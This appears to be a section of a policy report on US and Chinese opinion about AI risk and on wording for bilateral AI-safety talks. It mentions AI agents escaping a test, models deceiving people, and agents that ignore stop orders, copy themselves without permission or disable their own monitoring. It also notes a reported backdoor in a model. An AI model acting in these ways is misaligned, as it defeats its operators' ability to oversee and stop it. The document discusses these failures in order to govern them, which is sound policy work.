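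A real incident may persuade people more than a famous person's warning. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the American research firm Engagious first used warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in its focus groups, and participants treated the dangers as conjecture. The next round instead used an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI agent escaped its test. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Focus groups cannot give a reliable effect size, but this reaction suggests that speakers can discuss loss of control, and not only terrorism, without sounding like science fiction if they describe a real case.

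American support for the AI race depends on how the question is asked. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats saying so. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes an earlier survey that also found public opinion broadly in line with the White House's race language. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead as a result.

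A safety message that is popular in one country can alarm the other. TIME reported on a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 50% of American voters chose safety restrictions and 23% chose racing China. But under the safety option, the United States would use its advantage to prevent *any* country from building a powerful AI system, which Chinese officials would probably see as containment.

### What Chinese respondents fear

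Evidence from China is more limited. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 and based many of their questions on American polls.

| Question | Chinese students | US adults, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large AI systems for six months | 35% support | 51–61% support |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% agree | 55–82%, depending on wording |
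| Little or no worry about AI's effects on daily life | 49% | 72% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree | 44% say very or somewhat likely |

A warning about human extinction would therefore start with less support among these students. But 61% of them disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries. Only the daily-life question in the table used the exact wording of an American poll, and on it the students were more worried than the Americans. Even that comparison is between elite students and ordinary adults surveyed about a year apart. The students also gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have made some of them cautious in answering political questions.

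Misuse may be easier to raise. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a comparison of China and Germany, Chinese participants gave misuse of AI by criminals the highest possible risk score, 100%, and gave AI that surpasses human intelligence only 40%. Every person who rated criminal misuse chose the maximum, which suggests few people rated it. The result does fit wider Chinese attitudes, since people who like AI can worry about criminals using it without changing their opinion of the technology. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) reports that 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States.

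Public opinion is also a weak guide to what officials will accept. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving vehicles. Documents provide some of the missing evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that American politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, who called for outracing China through innovation, have used competition with China as an argument against regulation. Such statements show that politicians find race language useful, but not that a different message would change their votes.

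### Where specific wording fails

Governments disagree about whom even a specific term like "terrorist" covers. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorist lists, while China continued to treat it as a terrorist organisation. If the United States promised to help stop "terrorist use of AI", China could cite that promise when requesting information about Uyghur activists.

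"Non-state actor" is less emotional but also unclear. It could include a hacker who works secretly for a government, or an AI company that releases a model. Both countries supported a 2004 UN Security Council resolution on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that defines the term more narrowly, as a person or entity acting without the lawful authority of any state. Negotiators could borrow that definition for those weapons. A simpler option is to describe only the act, such as "using AI to make a biological weapon", since it is dangerous whoever does it.

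Software flaws raise a similar dispute over intent. Xiao describes how Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. Unlike "flaw", the word "backdoor" suggests that somebody put the weakness there. A notice that names the affected software and the repair would help users without settling whether anyone planted the weakness. Intelligence agencies in both countries may still prefer to keep some flaws secret.

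Detail can also reveal what a country can do. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that if participants stress AI-designed biological weapons, others may infer, correctly or not, that AI in the participants' country has become better at designing them. Details of a test may also help someone build the ability it measures. Sheehan's rule is to favour exchanges that improve safety much more than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

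Guest and Williams would reduce the danger by relying on published research and discussing how to govern tests. Their lower-risk topics also include technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system evade oversight. Sharing tests may therefore be safer for some listed dangers, such as loss of control, than for others, such as biological weapons.

Yet loss of control is the danger most likely to be missing from a list of misuse cases. None of the four leading topics in Kimmel's poll is about AI that evades its operators. Chinese scientists have raised this danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao's warning that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people". Keeping criminals away from such a model would not solve the problem, because it could cause harm while its authorised operators were using it.

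Negotiators can describe loss of control as specifically as they describe a weapon. They could list an AI agent that continues after an order to stop, one that copies itself to a computer without permission, and one that disables its own monitoring. They can use these descriptions without blaming a country or predicting superintelligence. These failures are still harder to discuss than terrorism, because the agent will often belong to a leading American or Chinese company, whose government would have to admit the failure to a rival.
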